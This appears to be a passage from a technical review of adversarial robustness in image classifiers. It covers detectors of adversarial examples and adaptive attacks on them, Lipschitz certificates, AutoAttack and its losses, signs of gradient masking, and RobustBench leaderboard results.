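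*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training on selective classification, in which a network may decline to answer when it is uncertain. For a WideResNet-34-10 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 86.8% on clean images and 97.5% under AutoAttack.

The higher figure is probably due in part to how AutoAttack works, so it may overstate how much easier attacks make errors to spot. AutoAttack's standard version returns the original picture when every attack fails. Only the misclassified pictures in the test are therefore perturbed, whereas PGD also perturbs the correctly classified ones.

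The study's main measure makes it possible to estimate the effect. The AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve) averages, over all possible shares of accepted pictures, the share of all pictures that the network accepts but gets wrong. With a for accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

A lower AUGRC is better. With Cutout, which blanks out part of each training picture, plain adversarial training had an AUGRC of 12.2% under AutoAttack but 15.5% under 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 52.1% under AutoAttack and should be at least that high under PGD. By the formula, its AUROC under PGD is then at most about 84%, compared with 97.1% under AutoAttack and 85.8% on clean pictures. If accuracy under PGD were 55%, the AUROC would be about 78%. Confidence is still a far better guide under PGD than it was for the standard network under BIM, but it is probably less reliable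 than on clean pictures.

A network with a high AUROC can also have few usable answers. Sournac and colleagues tested networks trained with three stronger methods and allowed at most 5% of the accepted predictions to be wrong. The networks could then accept between 18% and 26% of attacked pictures, even under AutoAttack.

Higher robust accuracy didn't reliably bring better rankings either. IKL-AT had an average accuracy of 69.9% over clean and attacked pictures, compared with 68.1% for plain adversarial training, but its AUGRC was slightly worse, at 8.00% against 7.85%. Sournac and colleagues' own method, which treats the outputs as evidence for each class and trains the network to keep that evidence stable under attack, improved on both measures, with an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.5%. However, these attacks were designed only to cause errors, and an attacker who also aimed for high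 confidence might do better.

### A detector that compares layers

Newer detectors also use information from inside the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that an attack's effect often grows sharply at one or two layers instead of steadily throughout the network. Its detector combines two scores, and neither requires attacked pictures for training.

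For the first score, small networks learn to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second score is closer to the noise test. It applies a few learned changes that have little effect on predictions for clean pictures, and takes the average of

ln(H × Δp / Δf)

H is the entropy of the original prediction, Δp measures how far the new probabilities are from complete certainty in the original class, and Δf measures how much the internal features moved. The detector ranks each of the two scores among those of clean pictures and converts each rank to a position on a normal curve. It then squares the two positions and adds them, so an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one.

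Against attackers unaware of the detector, the combined score had an AUROC of 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110. Yun and colleagues then tested attackers who knew how it worked. Their most direct attack minimises

−L(x + δ, y) + λ × D(x + δ)

where L is the classifier's loss, D is the detector's score and λ sets the balance between causing an error and avoiding detection. They also used Orthogonal-PGD, which adjusts each step so that progress against the classifier doesn't undo progress against the detector, and SimBA, which only queries the classifier's outputs.

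The table gives results at a budget of 8/255, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures. Robust accuracy here covers only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack. The system succeeds if the prediction doesn't change or the detector rejects the picture.

| Classifier | Attack | Robust accuracy of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | SimBA, 1,000 queries | 97.6% |
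| Standard | Orthogonal-PGD | 33.7% |
| Standard | Combined loss | 20.7% to 23.4% |
| Adversarially trained | Combined loss | 93.3% to 93.6% |

The SimBA result shows little about evasion because that attack is not designed to evade the detector. When the classifier is standard, the combined attack defeats the system on more than three-quarters of the images, even though the detector's AUROC against AutoAttack is nearly perfect. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the detector alone performs poorly under the combined attack.

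The result with an adversarially trained classifier is much better but needs further testing. PGD changed almost half of the correct predictions of Mądry and colleagues' network. If PGD did the same here, the detector would have to catch about six out of seven of those errors to reach 93%, although it caught only about one in five with the standard network. The combined attack may instead have caused few errors, because much of its optimization went into lowering the detector's score. The improvement is not specific to the new detector, since an older one called BEYOND improved by a similar amount with an adversarially trained classifier, from 19.5% to 93.2% at a false-alarm rate of 25%.

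The figure is consistent with Tramèr's reduction. If the adversarially trained network were right on 85% of clean pictures, the two together would imply a classifier with at least 74% robust accuracy at 4/255, allowing for the 5% of clean pictures rejected. Lee and Chung used a teacher with about that robust accuracy. The doubt is whether the attack was strong enough, and Yun and colleagues themselves call for stronger optimisation and repeated restarts.

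The false-alarm rate also depends on the source of the pictures. With its threshold set to flag 5% of 5,000 clean pictures, the detector flagged 5.6% of another 5,000 clean pictures. It could flag far more on a different kind of picture, until the researchers set a new threshold using clean pictures of that kind.

### A certificate based on the gap

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid an arms race with adaptive attackers by proving that certain attacks cannot escape detection. The proof uses a limit on how far a wrong class's logit can rise above the others.

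Suppose the list of logits never moves by more than L for each unit of Euclidean distance that the picture moves. The difference between two logits then changes by at most √2 × L per unit. Before a successful attack of length ε, the wrong class was behind, so afterwards its lead is at most

√2 × L × ε

With L at 2 and ε at 0.5, that is 1.41. A detector that rejects every input with a logit gap of 1.41 or less will catch every successful attack within the budget, however the attacker found it. It will also reject every clean picture with a gap that small. No attack within the budget can change the prediction for a picture with a larger gap, so in this simple form the detector accepts only provably stable predictions.

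The protection depends on what the defender knows about L. If a valid upper limit on L holds for all inputs, as in networks designed to have one, the certificate covers every successful attack within the stated Euclidean radius. For ordinary pretrained networks, known limits are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input. The certificate then holds only for attacked inputs where the estimate is large enough. On a CIFAR-10 VGG16, the detectors rejected every attack tested, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them. The detectors rejected the rest without a guarantee, and an adaptive attacker could look for inputs that the certificate doesn't cover.

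A detector that rejects every attack is less useful if it also rejects most clean pictures. At a radius of 0.5, one of the two detectors flagged 93.6% of clean pictures on the standard VGG16. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. This is consistent with adversarially trained networks having a higher ratio of logit gap to gradient gap.

A vision transformer on ImageNet had a false-alarm rate of only 3.6%, and every tested attack was detected, but the radius was 0.1. A change of that Euclidean length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, would alter each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Even the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 is less than a third of the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. The certificate doesn't cover attacks larger than its stated radius.

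## Checking a robustness claim with worst-case attacks

Whatever a classifier's logits are on clean pictures, they could have almost any values on nearby pictures unless something limits how fast they change. Showing that a classifier is robust therefore requires either proving such a limit or searching hard for perturbations that fool it.

### A large margin beside a steep slope

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, from October 2026, proves that a large margin and a small loss on a single picture don't limit how fast the logits change around it. For any positive margin, loss and rate of change, some classifier has a larger margin and a smaller loss at some point, while its logits change faster than that rate around the point. The proof constructs such a classifier with two classes.

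1. Pick a point x₀ and a direction u of length 1.
2. Set the second class's logit to 0 everywhere.
3. Set the first class's logit to A − n(x − x₀) · u. It equals A at x₀ and falls by n for each unit of distance in the direction u.
4. Make A large. The margin at x₀ is A and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᴬ), so the margin is large and the loss is tiny.
5. Make n as large as desired. This changes neither the margin nor the loss at x₀.

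When A is 20 and n is 10,000, the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but the prediction changes at a distance of A/n, or 0.002. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each value by about a hundredth of one brightness level.

The theorem is about fast change, which doesn't always cause an error. If A were a million and n still 10,000, the prediction would change only at a distance of 100, which is farther apart than any two CIFAR-10 pictures can be. The theorem also doesn't show that trained networks behave like the constructed classifier. That classifier is perfectly margin-consistent, because its logit gap at every point is n times the distance to the boundary. Its gaps rank inputs correctly, but converting a gap into a distance requires knowing n.

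### When a gap does guarantee safety

Suppose no perturbation within the budget can move any logit by more than d. The top logit can then fall by at most d while a rival rises by at most d, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2d. An image therefore keeps its predicted class if its top two logits differ by more than 2d. If d is 1.5, a gap of 4 is safe, but a gap of 2.5 might not be. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to limit the effect of random changes to a model's weights.

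The rule is conservative because the two logits may never move by the full d in opposite directions. When they tend to rise and fall together, a limit on how much their difference can change gives a lower threshold.

A Lipschitz bound is one way to obtain d. If a logit can change by at most L per unit of distance, d is L times the largest distance the budget allows. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 moves a picture a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. With L at 1, a gap above 3.5, about twice d, would be safe.

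It is hard to find a small enough L. A simple method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, then multiply these factors together. Suppose one layer triples horizontal distances and divides vertical ones by three, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave all distances unchanged, so the true L is 1, but the product is 9. If each layer of an 18-layer network inflated the bound by 50%, the final bound would be about 1,500 times too high, and so would the gap needed for a guarantee.

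A bound for all inputs also has to cover steep regions far from any real picture. A local bound, which applies only near one picture, can be much smaller, but testing pairs of nearby inputs can't establish it, because some untested pair may have a steeper slope. The training method in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training* scores each picture by the slope between it and an altered copy. The paper proves that this score can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant if the copy is close enough to the original. A high score is therefore evidence of instability, but a low one doesn't rule it out. The method's alterations include flips and erased patches, which usually move a picture far beyond a budget of 8/255.

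### Running the evaluation

Without a useful bound, a tester has to attack the network.

1. Fix the threat model. State how to measure a perturbation, its largest allowed size, the valid range of pixel values and what the attacker can see.
2. Measure accuracy on clean test pictures, then run AutoAttack on the same pictures.
3. Count a picture as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack.
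4. Compare the results of the separate attacks for signs that some of them malfunctioned.
5. Design adaptive attacks against any part of the network that might obstruct the standard ones, and report the lowest accuracy found.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, so that testers would not have to tune attacks for each new defence.

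| Attack | What it does | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raises the cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted logit ratio | Pushes the picture towards each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| FAB, targeted | Seeks the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| Square | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

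APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points (after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run). If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation so far. It does the same if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check.

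Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's estimate was only 0.03 points above the reported figure, even though the original evaluation had used 180 restarts.

A small advantage under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence. For example, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training* reports 38.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its method perturbs only a fifth of the training images, compared with 36.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Both figures come from 50-step PGD, so the lead needs checking with AutoAttack.

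### A loss that ignores shifting and scaling

Cross-entropy attacks can fail when a network's logits are very large. To avoid this, Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. For a picture of class y, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the true-class margin. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong, so an attacker tries to raise it.

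If someone multiplies every logit by a positive number a and adds b, the loss becomes

−[(az_y + b) − (a max_{i≠y} zᵢ + b)] / [(az₍₁₎ + b) − (az₍₃₎ + b)] = −a(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / [a(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)]

The b cancels within each difference and the a cancels in the ratio. For the cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −2/3. Adding 10 to every logit or doubling them all leaves it at −2/3, whereas doubling them lowers the cross-entropy from 0.17 to 0.02. The gradient of the DLR loss is also unchanged, so an attack follows the same direction at any temperature.

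AutoAttack uses a targeted version for each wrong class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator includes the fourth-largest logit because the original denominator would equal the difference in the numerator whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third. The loss would then stay at −1, leaving the attacker no gradient to follow.

Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the plain difference between logits and 48.5% with the untargeted DLR loss. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding the softmax, although the plain difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks.

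### Signs that an attack has failed

The separate results often show whether an attack can be trusted. The table gives accuracy after each attack for four of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
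| Level-set training | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other. Square does worse, as expected, because it has less information. The cross-entropy attack hardly works on the level-set network, whose developers trained it by controlling the position of its decision boundary. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry in the attack's gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate result.

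The last network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Square finds far more errors in it than any gradient-based attack does, a strong sign that the gradients are misleading.

This sign has exceptions. On MNIST, Square matched or beat the gradient-based attacks on all nine networks tested, including one whose proven robust accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack. The sign is a reason to try stronger attacks, but it does not prove on its own that a defence has failed.

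Defences with a random component need a modified procedure because their gradients change from one run to the next. For such networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. The robust accuracy of one defence fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

### Unusual logits as a warning

Clean logits can help identify networks on which an attack is likely to fail. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) compared 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. Cross-entropy PGD overestimated robust accuracy by more than seven points on each of the four networks with unusual logits, confidence or gradients, and by less on the other 15.

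Two of the four were overconfident, averaging about 95% confidence, compared with 67% for the ordinary networks. One of the overconfident networks had very large logits. The other came from MMA training, which also produced the network with the lowest margin consistency in Ngnawé and colleagues' study. The remaining two had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 51%. Their probabilities barely changed between attack steps, which weakened the attack.

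Schwinn and colleagues responded with a loss called Jitter. It divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies by 10 and applies the softmax. It then adds random noise and measures the Euclidean distance from the correct label. The noise makes the attack likelier to try more of the wrong classes. The table compares untargeted APGD attacks using four losses. Its last column gives RobustBench's AutoAttack figure for each training method.

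| Training method | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | Jitter | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 52.3% | 47.8% | 21.3% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA | 50.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.9% | 41.4% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 61.7% | 60.6% | 60.9% | 60.1% | 59.5% |

Jitter was the strongest of the four losses on all 19 networks. On the first network in the table, rescaling the logits produced most of the improvement, cutting accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3% before the other changes. On most of the other networks, the choice of loss changed accuracy by only a few points.

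A scale-free loss doesn't fix every failure. DLR was the weakest of the four on the MMA network, where it never got a picture misclassified as a car or a truck. AutoAttack targets each wrong class in turn, which probably explains much of its lower figure. Jitter lacks DLR's protection against shifts. Adding 1,000 to each of the cat picture's logits would change its rescaled values from 10, 5 and 2.5 to about 10, 9.98 and 9.97, making the classes look almost tied.

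### Rankings can change with more attack steps

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, a paper from September 2026, separate a picture's starting margin from the amount an attack removes. Let M be the true-class margin on the clean picture and P the fall predicted by a straight-line estimate, which is the budget times the size of the margin's gradient. Let D₁ be the actual fall after one attack step and D_k the largest fall found by a k-step attack or the single step. Huang and colleagues divide everything by P to remove the effect of logit scale:

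- slack, λ = M/P
- shortfall, κ = (P − D₁)/P
- drift, ρ = (D_k − D₁)/P

The image withstands the attack if λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0, which is equivalent to M > D_k. The slack is Shafahi and colleagues' estimated input margin divided by the attack budget, calculated for the strongest rival class on the clean image.

Suppose M is 3, P is 2, D₁ is 1.6 and D_k is 3.2. The slack is 1.5, the shortfall 0.2 and the drift 0.8, so the total is −0.1 and the attack succeeds. This picture would have counted as safe under both the straight-line estimate and the one-step attack.

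Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image networks, training only a new last layer for each on 100 ImageNet classes. They kept the perturbation size fixed and increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 200. For one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4%. For another, DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

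A network's survival rate after 10 steps did not predict how much it would lose (rank correlation −0.006). The median drift after 10 steps predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.811. Dividing the extra fall by the clean margin instead of P lowered the correlation to 0.488, so the clean margin was a poor scale even for this purpose.

Drift could therefore help testers decide which networks to attack more thoroughly. If they had time to run the 200-step attack on only 11 networks and chose those with the most drift, all 11 would be among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing the 11 with the highest 10-step survival would find five of the 17, about as many as a random choice. Testing all 42 networks took 41 hours of processor time with 200 steps and about two with 10, so choosing by drift could save many hours.

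These results may not carry over to adversarially trained networks. Summers and Dinneen's adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy when they ran PGD for much longer. Huang and colleagues also used very small perturbations, such as 0.375/255 per pixel value in one set of tests. A tester can check any network for the problem by adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.

### AutoAttack and the current leaders

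In April 2026, the highest-ranked network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th of 99, with 44.0% robust accuracy. None of the entries was from 2025 or 2026, which may reflect fewer submissions as well as slower progress in the field.

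The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, which is sometimes lower than the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. The gap matters most when developers have added a component to an existing robust network.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
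| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

All three additions appear to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but after further attacks, all three networks score below the originals. MeanSparse filters the network's internal features, and the attack that succeeded against it replaced the filter with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. To attack the network with the neural ODE block, testers made perturbations on the original network and used them against the modified one. Both attacks are adaptive, and neither is part of AutoAttack.

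The original *RobustBench* paper anticipated this problem and invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers so that developers don't tailor defences to AutoAttack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) object more generally that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that evaluators don't enforce computing budgets consistently. A tester should therefore report the software version and the number of queries as well as the attack's name.

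Networks that resist AutoAttack also seem to resist attackers with less access. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested ImageNet networks against attacks that don't use the target's gradients. One of the strongest, LGV, succeeded 87.4% of the time against a standard network but only 2.2% of the time against an adversarially trained one from 2020. Preparing the perturbations on a robust network raised success rates by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

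### Upper and lower bounds

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives only a lower bound because it counts the pictures for which a proof rules out every successful perturbation, such as correctly classified ones with gaps above 2d, and omits safe pictures that the proof can't cover.

The two bounds can be close when developers train a network to be easy to verify. Croce and Hein's most robust MNIST network has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% and an attacked accuracy of 93.96% at a budget of 0.3, so its true robust accuracy is within a 0.64-point range. A five-layer CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has bounds of 32.24% and 32.64% at 8/255.

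Getting that precision means accepting much lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the verifiable network classifies only 44.7% of clean pictures correctly. The leading network classifies more than twice as many correctly, but its 73.7% robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and RobustBench lists no proven figure for it.
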